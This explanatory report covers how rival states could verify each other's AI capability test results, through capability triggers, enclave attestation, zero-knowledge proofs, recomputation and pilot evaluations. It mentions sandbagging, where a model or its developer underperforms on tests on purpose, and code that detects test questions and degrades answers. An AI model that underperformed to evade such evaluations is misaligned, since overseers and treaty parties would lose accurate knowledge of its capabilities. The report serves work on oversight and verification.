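# Attested AI Capability Tests and Whether the Tests Are Valid

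## Capability triggers and the two questions any test result raises

A capability trigger is a clause in an agreement about artificial intelligence (AI) that requires a halt, or some other action, once an AI model reaches a stated level of measured ability. AI companies already make similar promises voluntarily. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call them if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take some precaution before going further if a model proves capable of something dangerous. Such promises are harder to rely on between rival states. Each side gives up an advantage by stopping, and for evidence that nobody needs to stop yet, each side must rely on tests that the other ran on its own model. Making that evidence believable is partly a problem in computer security and partly one in the science of testing,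 and the security part is much closer to being solved.

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to halt the training of any AI model that can give a novice substantial help towards making a biological weapon. They choose a test of 100 tasks and agree that a model has reached the trigger if it completes 60 or more. A trains a new model, runs the test, reports a score of 41 and continues training.

B has to decide what to conclude from the score of 41. One worry is that A did not run the test as reported. A could have tested a smaller, weaker model and hidden the large one. It could also have swapped some of the tasks for harder ones, marked right answers wrong, or made up the score. So B asks whether the agreed code and data ran, unaltered, on the stated model and gave the stated score. If so, the result has execution integrity.

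Even if B is fully satisfied on that point, the score could still mislead. The 100 tasks might be exam questions about microbiology, while most novices fail at the practical laboratory work. The agreed prompts might be clumsy, so that a determined user could get far more out of the model than the test showed. Or A may have trained the model to do badly on questions of this kind, which researchers call sandbagging (the term also covers a model that underperforms without its developer's instruction). In each case the test ran exactly as agreed, so B's other question is whether the score measures the capability that the agreement is about. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that capability.

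A test can also overstate how dangerous a model is. If the tasks reward recall of facts found in any library, a harmless model might score 70, and A would needlessly halt an expensive training run. A therefore has its own reasons to care about validity, regardless of what B thinks.

Execution integrity concerns an event, so B can hope for something close to a yes or a no, whereas validity concerns how to interpret the result and comes in degrees. B asks about integrity because it distrusts A. It would still have doubts about validity if A were its closest ally, and A's own scientists would have them even if B did not exist. Scher and Thiergart also write that the difficulty of measuring the right thing is not specific to verification. B needs a good answer to both questions, because it learns very little about weapons from a perfectly authenticated score of 41 on a poor test, and an excellent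 test is no use to it if A invented the score.

### What a capability evaluation consists of

A capability evaluation runs tasks on an AI model and turns its outputs into a score meant to show what the model can do. Running the tasks is easier than specifying the test. A and B must first agree on a test specification, which sets out everything that defines the test, and most of its contents are matters of judgement.

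A and B begin with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. They have to decide whether the novice is a person with no scientific training or a student with two years of biology, and whether to compare the model's help with that of a search engine, a textbook or an older AI model that anyone can download. Next they write tasks that stand in for the real activity, because nobody will let a novice attempt the real one. Each task needs an entry in an answer key, and the answers need a grading rule, since a model that writes three paragraphs of advice will seldom match the key word for word. A and B also have to specify which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how much computing time it may use. Finally, they set the threshold. They chose 60 because they judged 59 to be tolerable, not because there is a natural cutoff at 60.

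The settings for tools and effort can greatly change a test result. The same model may do much better with a careful prompt, a web browser and fifty attempts than with a bare question. Drawing out a model's full ability by such means, or by further training, is called elicitation. An effective evaluation may require fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of examples, or an examination of the model's internal workings. Scher and Thiergart therefore warn against picturing an evaluation as a fixed list of questions that a model answers once.

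A and B therefore face a trade-off. A fixed list of questions is simple to approve in advance and run under seal. An open-ended investigation by skilled testers would probably tell B more, but the two states would have to agree on which code the testers may run and what they may see while running it. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors working inside a well-guarded data centre that both sides trust might suit this kind of testing better than sealed hardware.

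### Why tie a limit to capability

An agreement could avoid tests altogether by limiting computing power. Developers train large models on many specialised chips, and a treaty could forbid any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Scher and Thiergart build much of their report around such a limit, and they cite the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) as examples of policymakers' attention to the size of training runs. Such a limit is attractive because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few firms can make the advanced ones. States can also apply the limit before a model exists.

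The limit, though, applies to training compute, which is an input. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of the same report, describes compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. As algorithms improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so a cap that prevents a capability one year may allow it a few years later. Developers can also spread a run over many smaller data centres, or improve a model after the main training run. For A and B, a compute cap could stop a huge model with no special skill in biology and allow a small one trained almost entirely on biology.

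Scher and Thiergart judge evaluations to be a more direct measure of progress in AI capabilities than compute thresholds. They also argue that if states could evaluate each other's models, each could see that the other was keeping to an agreement to move slowly, which might ease the pressure to race.

A capability trigger is more direct than a compute cap, but it relies on a test score, which needs interpretation in a way that a count of operations does not. If a state moves from a compute cap to a capability trigger, the treaty's limit therefore depends on whether the test is valid. Timing is also a problem, because A can test a model only after training at least part of it, and the model may cross the threshold between tests. A treaty could use both kinds of limit, with a compute cap to decide which models need testing and a capability trigger to decide which must stop.

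All this is still only proposed, and neither the United States nor China has announced a capability trigger. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with its next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) listed shared testing methods among the dialogue's purposes. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month. The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

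### Three criteria for a result that a rival could use

Scher and Thiergart treat testing a rival's model as one of three verification problems, along with locating AI chips and checking that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. They assume the rival is a state that has ample money and expertise and has decided to cheat. An evaluation has to meet three criteria to be usable against such a state.

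The tested model has to be the one that came out of a declared training run or the one that A actually uses. Even without bad faith, the wrong model can be tested. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between giving it to outside testers and releasing it.

Both sides also have secrets to keep. A will not hand over the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who has them can run the model. If B wrote the tasks, it will not want A to read them beforehand and coach the model, and tasks about biological weapons can be hazardous in themselves. A and B will take part only if their secrets are protected, though this protection has no bearing on whether the 41 is true.

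Finally, the evaluation must be valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Scher and Thiergart call such an evaluation "effective."

They consider the methods for establishing model identity and preserving secrecy "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations". The main tool is a secure enclave (the industry term is trusted execution environment), a hardware-isolated, encrypted environment that even the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. A and B approve the test code together, the code runs inside the enclave, and the hardware issues an attestation, a signed statement of which software ran there. By comparing digital fingerprints of the model at different times, B can check that the model A tested is the same one A trained or deployed. The scheme needs A's participation but does not depend on A's honesty. This is a large improvement on external evaluations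 at the time of the report, which rested almost entirely on trust that the developer was not acting as an adversary.

The qualifier "in theory" matters in that verdict, because Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a state that has physical possession of them, as A would. In late 2024 they estimated that a working proof that the same model appears in training, testing and deployment would take one to four years. If the hardware has flaws that can't be repaired, they expect new chips to take several years. In the meantime B could send inspectors to watch A's staff run the test. Scher and Thiergart think states could arrange that within a year, though inspectors who see enough to be sure which model is being tested may also see things that A wants to hide.

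Scher and Thiergart are much less hopeful about effectiveness, which they call "a complex and long-term scientific endeavor". Testers may fail to draw out abilities that users will later find, because they lack time, access or a technique that nobody has discovered yet. The developer or the model may be sandbagging. A set of tests may leave out whole categories of danger, and some dangers appear only when a model interacts with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to five years to solve one part of the problem, which is proving that testers have elicited enough of a model's ability to make the result reliable even against sandbagging. They note that this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

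That caution is still warranted. As of 2026, according to MIRI, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, though evaluations might catch up if an international agreement slowed progress at the frontier. This is plausible, but it creates a circular problem for A and B. Their agreement slows AI only when a test shows danger, and the tests may become good enough to show danger only after something else has slowed AI.

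### A verified rule and its purpose

There is a further gap even if A and B meet all three criteria. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the research organisation RAND, describes how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One example, close to the case of A and B, is a rule that new frontier models must be tested for how much they would increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and that developers must deal with any unmanageable risk before wide deployment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues observe that most of the verification work is the same whatever the rule. Verifiers need to establish which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run whatever tests the agreement names.

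This lets engineers build the machinery before anyone has settled on the right test. It also means that the machinery will work as well for a badly chosen rule as for a good one. Baker and colleagues state that even if a verifier confirmed beyond doubt that a model scores below some number on a risk evaluation, states would still need a separate analysis to determine whether that technical rule addresses the concern behind it.

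That separate analysis includes the question of validity, but their point also covers whether a rule based on a valid test would prevent harm. Suppose A and B had a flawless test of how much a model helps novices. The danger might still come mainly from trained biologists, for whom the model removes the one obstacle they could not overcome alone. Or the trigger might come too late, because halting training does nothing about a model that people are already using. In both cases the score is accurate and the test measures exactly what its specification names, but the rule fails to prevent the weapon.

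A could also own a second model that it never declared, and a test result, however well attested, covers only the model that A chose to present. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, checking evaluation results is one of four tasks. Verifiers must also confirm that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, that all the computing time in known data centres is accounted for, and that no hidden data centres exist. To learn about anything the test doesn't cover, B would have to rely on other sources, including its own spies. Scher and Thiergart think that intelligence agencies could often spot a far more capable model from its effects on an economy or an army, but that two of the most important uses, cyber operations and the development of further AI, may be hard to detect.

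## What an enclave attestation proves about a test run

State A has reported a score of 41, and state B wants evidence that the agreed test produced it. If A ran the test in a secure enclave, the score comes with an attestation, whose signature B can check almost instantly. Judging how much the signature proves takes longer, because it depends on a chain of steps, and B has to trust somebody at nearly every step.

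### From the chip's key to the signed score

The chain of trust begins when the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, for which the manufacturer publishes a certificate. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement the root of trust. It fails if the secrets leak or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys with which it issues certificates. So even before A loads any software, B has to trust the manufacturer to be honest and to protect these secrets and keys.

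When the enclave starts, it measures its own software. A measurement is a hash, a short string computed from a file, and altering even one character of the file changes the hash. Each layer hashes the next before passing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application that will run the test, so nobody can swap a layer without changing a hash. The vendor keeps the code of the lowest layers closed, so B can't inspect it. Trask and colleagues accept this because B already relies on the same vendor for the signature. They add that every customer gets identical code, so the machine's operator can't target one victim. This is a good answer to the risk of a dishonest operator, but B still has no protection if the vendor is dishonest.

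B sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the chip then signs a report containing the nonce and the hashes. Without the nonce, A could show B an old report from a machine that now runs something else.

B then verifies the report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes a similar scheme for grant applications, lists three checks. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement must match a reference that B trusts, and the nonce must be fresh. If all three checks pass, B has evidence that a genuine enclave started up with the approved software.

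The evidence covers the software only as it was at startup. An administrator who could log in afterwards might change the code without changing the report. The approved software therefore has to be a stripped-down version with remote login disabled and tight limits on what it can send out. To know that it meets these conditions, B must read the source code or trust someone who has.

B also needs to know what the hashes should be. If the software's developers publish the source code and make the build reproducible, anyone who compiles it gets an identical file and so the same hash. B can compile it itself or ask a neutral laboratory to. A single honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. If the build isn't reproducible, B can tell that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but not which one.

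At start-up the enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in the signed report. Once A and B are satisfied, each uses that key to open an encrypted channel that ends inside that particular enclave. A sends the model's weights, and B sends the tasks and the answer key. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using another key that it destroys when the enclave stops. Trask and colleagues do not describe the system as trustless. The manufacturer and the data centre's operator could defeat it together, so A and B have to trust them not to.

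A also worries that the tasks, which it can't read, might cause the model to reveal its weights bit by bit. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could insist on a program that outputs very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", and that lets the test run the model but not read individual weights.

The enclave then runs the test, signs the score together with the hashes of the model and the test, and shuts down. B doesn't have to trust anyone new at this point, but it does depend on the program it approved earlier, because a bug in the grading code would produce a wrong score with a valid signature.

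### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) turns this chain into a full protocol and reports a working prototype. The protocol involves a model provider, an auditor who owns the test, and users who later want to know whether they are talking to the model the auditor tested. In the running example, A is the provider and B is the auditor.

The protocol has three parts, and the first is optional. If the model is too big for the audit enclave, A first uploads it to another enclave, which compresses it. That enclave hashes the original and compressed versions and signs the pair of hashes, so that B can later confirm that one came from the other. The audit takes place in a fresh enclave. A uploads the model, and B uploads the audit code and the dataset, all encrypted. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, which prevents either side's code from interfering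 with the measuring and signing. The audit code produces one aggregate result, which the enclave publishes to a public log with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model, the code and the data. In the last part, a user sends a question to a model in another enclave, which shuts down if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Otherwise, the user receives an answer with a signature linking it to the audit result.

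The test cannot run without B, because each run needs a fresh enclave with a fresh key, and B has to encrypt its tasks for that key. A therefore can't secretly run the test twenty times and publish the lowest score.

The printed protocol is incomplete in some respects. Schnabl and colleagues leave out protection against replayed messages, which they acknowledge any real system would need. They also describe the score as bound to the hashes of the model and the test, but the final step of their pseudocode signs only the hashes. Engineers building this for A and B would have to make the signature cover the score too, or whoever relayed the message could change a 70 to a 41.

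The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The enclave had limited memory and no access to a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which developers normally run such models, so the researchers compressed the model by storing its weights at 4 bits each instead of 16. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, summaries of news articles, and toxic conversation. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors without an enclave and the full-precision model on a GPU.

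| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, no enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Compressed model, no enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Full-precision model, GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' own figures, the attested run cost about 48 times as much as running the model on a GPU. They give the cost as 21.7 times, but that ratio compares an ordinary processor with a GPU and leaves out the enclave, which more than doubles the cost again.

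The accuracy figures matter more for a treaty. The attested score of 51.4% is for the compressed model, while the full-precision model scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to precision and to the amount of text the model could take in at once. Formatting also explains some of it, because the compressed model scores 57.4% if one ignores answers that the grading software couldn't parse. The scores are noisy too, with the compressed model ranging from 48.6% to 52.6% across the three set-ups.

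Suppose that A's full model would score 64 on the agreed test, over the trigger of 60, and that compression lowers its score by seven points. The enclave would then attest a 57. B could verify that the compressed model came from the full one by the agreed method, and every signature would be valid, but A would continue training a model that exceeds the trigger. Schnabl and colleagues describe the signed link between the two models as a way to convince others that an audit of the smaller one is a valid approximation. The link proves where the smaller model came from, but A and B would have to measure separately, for each kind of task, how closely its abilities match the original's. Requiring A to test the full model would be simpler.

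This has since become much easier. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart noted that Nvidia's enclave technology worked only on a single GPU. By June 2026 the Brussels think tank Pour Demain had run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight Nvidia GPUs in enclave mode (McCann-Sayles and Verma 2026, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*). McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave platform Pour Demain used. Enclave mode added 33–38% to the running time, mostly because of how Pour Demain's tools for inspecting the model's internals made it run. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the overhead at 5–7% for ordinary use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues 2026) likewise reports less than 7% for a model of the size that Schnabl and colleagues tested, and almost nothing for a larger one.

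*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current enclaves as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. A capability trigger would mainly concern these models.

### Two trials between organisations

Cambridge researchers controlled both the model and the test. It is harder to show that two organisations with confidential information to protect will accept such an arrangement, and there have been two attempts to do so.

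OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data that its owners don't share, organised the earlier one in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small rehearsal in which Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, as a stand-in for its own. The institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio, and the evaluation ran on an Nvidia GPU in Microsoft's cloud. Neither side had secrets to protect, and both could read all the code, including the model's architecture. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

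The second attempt used real secrets. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced an evaluation that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. "Double-blind" means that the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two evaluators tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first, using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

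The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. The enclave ran in Google's cloud on a machine with one Nvidia H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the uploads and approvals.

In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege. Both parties request the signed hashes and check them. The model's owner can publish a mock interface, which has the same inputs and outputs as the real model but contains nothing confidential, so that the evaluator can write compatible test code. Each side then uploads its real assets and the code that handles them. The code runs only after both sides have approved it, and they agree in advance who receives the result.

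The code for running a commercial model contains trade secrets, and the code for grading it may too, so the two sides can't simply approve each other's code by reading all of it. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out part of its code if a checking tool in the enclave confirms that the hidden part uses only operations on an agreed allowlist. They argue that any program breaks down into elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and that these aren't secret. None of the allowed operations can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can't leak the other side's secrets.

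The allowlist is a clever way to protect secrecy, but it does much less to make the score trustworthy. A programmer can build almost any behaviour out of harmless arithmetic, including a routine that recognises test questions and degrades the answers. AVERI had little reason to fear that Google would do this, but B would have strong reason to fear it from A. B would probably want to see the hidden code, or at least proof that the same code runs whenever A uses the model.

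Trask and colleagues report several shortfalls in the pilot. They had planned to run the model using only components from open-source libraries, so that everything else could be inspected or held to the allowlist, but this required too much engineering work. Some of Google's proprietary code therefore ran without either safeguard, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated its build process. But no one outside Google can reproduce an individual build, because the process uses Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

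That made Google the owner of the model, the operator of the cloud and part of the checking process. The 2024 rehearsal separated these roles better, since Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation and neither owned the model or the test. Grading is another weakness, because AVERI's staff decrypted and evaluated the model's answers. At least some of the grading therefore appears to have depended on trusting AVERI and not on the enclave. If B's staff graded A's model this way, A would have no protection against an inflated score.

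The pilot did not test a dangerous capability either. The AILuminate prompts tried to draw harmful content out of the model on subjects including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, graders mark each response as "violating" or "non-violating". A model that refused every question about weapons would get a perfect mark, however much it knew. MLCommons warns that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the benchmark has found no critical weakness. A capability trigger concerns what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Trask and colleagues publish no scores from either evaluation, which is reasonable for a trial of the method but means readers learn nothing about Gemini.

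The pilot does establish that a large company will put a commercial model into an enclave with a test it cannot read, and that the owners of a confidential test will accept the same arrangement. As in 2024, Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review caused more delay than computing did. In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work on evaluations where models, data or benchmarks must stay confidential, for reasons that include national security. The planned outputs are voluntary standards and best practices, and the stated aims do not include verifying another state's compliance.

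### Why a rival could refuse the same assumptions

The pilot's partners had to assume that the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturers would not collude against them. This is easy for AVERI to accept, because Google, Intel and Nvidia would risk a great deal of business and gain only access to some benchmark prompts.

Now suppose A is the United States and B is China. American companies design the chips, the data centre is in the United States, and the question is whether A has a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The reward for cheating is far greater, and A's government can pressure companies in its jurisdiction. Allen and colleagues point out that the technical design would not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations for a fake enclave. B would see a valid signature, the right hashes and its own nonce. Baker and colleagues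 single out verification between the United States and China as the case where distrust of a chip's designers and makers matters most.

China has already voiced this kind of distrust. In July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia intended to sell in China (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. Whether or not the suspicion had any basis, a government that doubts Nvidia's chips in its own data centres is unlikely to accept Nvidia's signature on a rival's test result.

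Even if the manufacturer is honest, B might still hesitate, because Baker and colleagues judge the security record of such hardware to be mixed at best and don't expect current or next-generation AI chips to be robust. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly concludes that when trusted hardware sits in the data centre of a well-resourced adversary state, its attestations are probably not enough on their own. It suggests adding outside measurements such as power consumption.

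Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it prefers. A could run the test once on an American chip and once on a Chinese one. If both runs gave 41, B would have that score signed by a manufacturer it trusts. Using both chips would also increase the risk of a leak for both sides, because a single compromised enclave is enough to expose the model or the test. A would be loading its most valuable weights onto a chip that its rival had designed, and B's tasks would still pass through an American one.

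*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding devices to AI chips to do the inspecting, because it is hard to find an institution that all the major powers would trust to inspect on their behalf. The devices would have a fully open design that every state could audit and enclosures that could resist tampering even by a state. Baker and colleagues think that disclosing chip designs extensively and checking the finished hardware might also resolve the worry about suppliers, though fixing the chips already in use could mean replacing millions of them. Cryptographic proofs that need no trusted hardware would avoid the problem altogether, but they are still far slower.

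If B trusts the manufacturer, the operator and the approved code, B can conclude from the attestation that comes with A's score that an enclave ran the test on the model, that both matched the hashes given, and that the result was 41. B can also conclude that this same enclave started up with the approved software on a genuine chip, and that its signed report contained B's nonce.

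## Zero-knowledge proofs and the identity of the tested model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. B could use one to check A's score of 41 without relying on an enclave or its manufacturer.

The hidden data here are the model's weights, W, and the test data, D, meaning the tasks and the answer key. Before the test, A publishes a commitment to W. This is a short cryptographic value that fixes the file without revealing it, so that A can't swap the weights later unnoticed. Another commitment fixes D. The two states also publish E, the program that runs the model on the tasks and grades its answers. A then proves that it knows a W and a D such that:

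- commit(W) = c
- commit(D) = d
- E(W, D) = s

B sees c, d, E and the score s, but not W or D. Completeness means that if A's model scores 41, A can produce a proof that B will accept. Soundness means that if the model doesn't score 41, A has only a negligible chance of getting B to accept a proof that it does. Zero knowledge means that B learns nothing about W and D beyond the truth of the statement.

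E is an input to the proof, and A and B can choose any program for it. If E ignored the model and always printed 41, A could give a sound proof that E(W, D) = 41 for every model it owns. Realistic mistakes in E, such as an overly strict grading rule, are harder to spot, but A's proof would still be sound and the score would still be uninformative.

The prover has to know both W and D. If A is the prover, B must give A its tasks, so the proof conceals them from outsiders but not from A.

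### An early design and its successors

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for arbitrary kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check quickly without exchanging messages with the prover. The developer first converts the model into a circuit, which is a list of elementary arithmetic steps. The software uses the circuit to make one key for producing proofs and another for checking them. The developer then runs the model normally on the test data and saves each input and output. For each pair, the software generates a proof that includes a hash of the weights, H(W), and the developer packages these proofs into an attestation. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that a model with the same H(W) produces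 it.

A simple bundle of proofs lets anyone recalculate the score, but it also exposes every answer the model gave, which A and B would be unlikely to accept for a test about weapons. A further proof can take the answers as hidden inputs and reveal only the score, though B then has to inspect the scoring code as well. The system also needs a set of public parameters, and anyone who could recover the random numbers used to generate them could undermine its security. Many parties can contribute randomness, and the parameters are safe as long as at least one destroys its share. If A and B both contribute, each rival has to trust only itself.

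The language model in these experiments had about 250,000 parameters, and South and colleagues acknowledged that the method was too slow for frontier models. They met another difficulty, largely unrelated to model size, when they tried HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token (a word or a fragment of one), so grading it is a simple comparison, but each HumanEval answer is a program. To certify the score while hiding the program, the developer would have to prove that each token followed from the ones before it and that the program ran correctly. States that choose E with proofs in mind may therefore come to favour short exam questions, which are a weak substitute for practical laboratory work, and South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

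*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) has since presented a provable version of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) have the auditor fix the scoring rule and the developer commit to the weights before the auditor picks any test material. The developer can't train the model on tasks it hasn't seen, but it sees them afterwards, so B would need new ones for the next test. Liang and colleagues' results for models of up to 13 billion parameters are sums of benchmarks of separate operations, not measurements of one complete proof. They leave to future work protocols in which several parties set the challenge or jointly hold the model without revealing the weights.

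Most proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas AI chips round fractions as they go. Developers therefore prove the score of a converted copy of the model, and B has to ask how closely the copy matches the original, as with the compressed model in the enclave. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the conversion by spot-checking the chip's own arithmetic within a rounding tolerance, but at the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. The method is meant to catch companies that secretly serve customers a cheaper model, which changes nearly everything. Song explicitly doesn't promise to catch small changes, and A might need to alter only a few words to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

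*Sable* (2026) reports that proving time per parameter and token fell about fifty-fold between a 2024 system and FlashProve, a 2026 system, partly because of better hardware. However, Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71–93 times what an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to read the same input.

### Graders, tools and people

Testers often have a second model grade long answers. E then has to include the grader, and A and B must commit to its weights too. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves scores from committed grading models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. An ordinary proof that the grader ran correctly stayed valid when they substituted details such as which request the score belonged to, so their design also ties each score to its request. A and B would similarly need to tie each grade to the exact answer that A's model gave. The proof begins after other software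 has turned the text into numbers, so B would have to check that conversion separately. Liao and colleagues don't claim to prove that the grader is well trained or unbiased, so if it marks terse but correct laboratory advice as wrong, B will still receive a valid proof of that mark.

When a model uses tools, the session includes results that the model didn't compute. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove a whole session of model outputs and tool calls together. Each tool result needs its own proof, either that a program ran correctly or that the data came over an authenticated web connection. They demonstrated this with GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. An authentic web page can still be wrong, and Song lists the truth of tool outputs among the things that FlashProve-Next doesn't cover.

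A proof can't cover what people do in a test, because nobody can write a person as a fixed function. Suppose A gives fifty novices access to the model and has observers mark their laboratory work. A proof could cover the model's side of each conversation and the arithmetic that turns the marks into a score, but the marks would enter as signed data. B would have to trust the observers and believe that the novices were novices and tried hard, so it would probably want its own people present.

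### Recomputation on a machine both sides trust

A and B could also rerun the test. A records the inputs, outputs and settings, and a machine that both states trust runs the same inputs through the same weights and compares the results. Rounding has made this comparison difficult. Chips add numbers in different orders under different conditions, so an honest rerun may not match exactly, and A could pass off the effects of cheating as rounding error. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check outputs despite these differences.

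*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the differences mostly vanish if the verifier knows enough about the original run, including the chip model, the software versions, the number format, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed at once. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. A treaty could forbid these routines. Cankaya also wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the results of several Nvidia chips bit for bit. Most tests covered separate parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, and one covered a complete pass. If this scales, A and B could do at least some of the checking on simple processors that both have vetted, without a second set of advanced AI chips.

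The trusted machine has to hold both the weights and the tasks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests keeping the machine's code simple, even if that makes it slower, and having independent teams operate several isolated copies. Baker and colleagues describe small computing clusters that both states could physically secure and that would let a lot of information in but very little out.

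Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, contrast the trust in hardware vendors that enclaves require with the cryptographic assumptions behind zero-knowledge proofs. With recomputation added, B's options look like this:

| Method | What it proves | Whom B must trust | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Approved software ran the test on a model with a given hash and gave this score | The chip's manufacturer and the data centre's operator | Weights from B, tasks from A |
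| Zero-knowledge proof | E(W, D) = s for the committed weights and tasks | The cryptography and the checking software; in some systems, one contributor to the setup | Weights from B; A sees the tasks if it is the prover |
| Recomputation | A rerun gives the same outputs | Whoever built and guards the shared machine | Weights and tasks, if the machine leaks neither |

### Linking the tested model to training and use

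None of these methods stops A from committing to a weak model and keeping a stronger one elsewhere. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) proposes that a trusted registrar check a model's declared structure and publish an identifier for the model before anyone uses it. This stops A from switching weights after registration, but the registrar sees only the models that A submits.

B can learn more by checking whether the model in later use has the same hash as the tested one. South and colleagues describe what they call a Volkswagen scenario, in which a vendor reports safety results for one model and then serves customers another. They propose letting users demand a proof that an answer came from a model with the tested H(W). The proof can be produced after the answer, so it doesn't slow the service down, and if users demand proofs at random, a vendor that cheats regularly risks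 being caught. A late proof is slightly weaker, because it shows only that the vendor has a model that could have given the answer, not that this model gave it at the time.

This only works for models whose answers B can see. *AViD Workshop 2026* recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release in early 2026 because the model could help with cyberattacks. Checks on Anthropic's public service would not have covered Mythos. A might likewise reserve its most capable model for its army or its own AI researchers.

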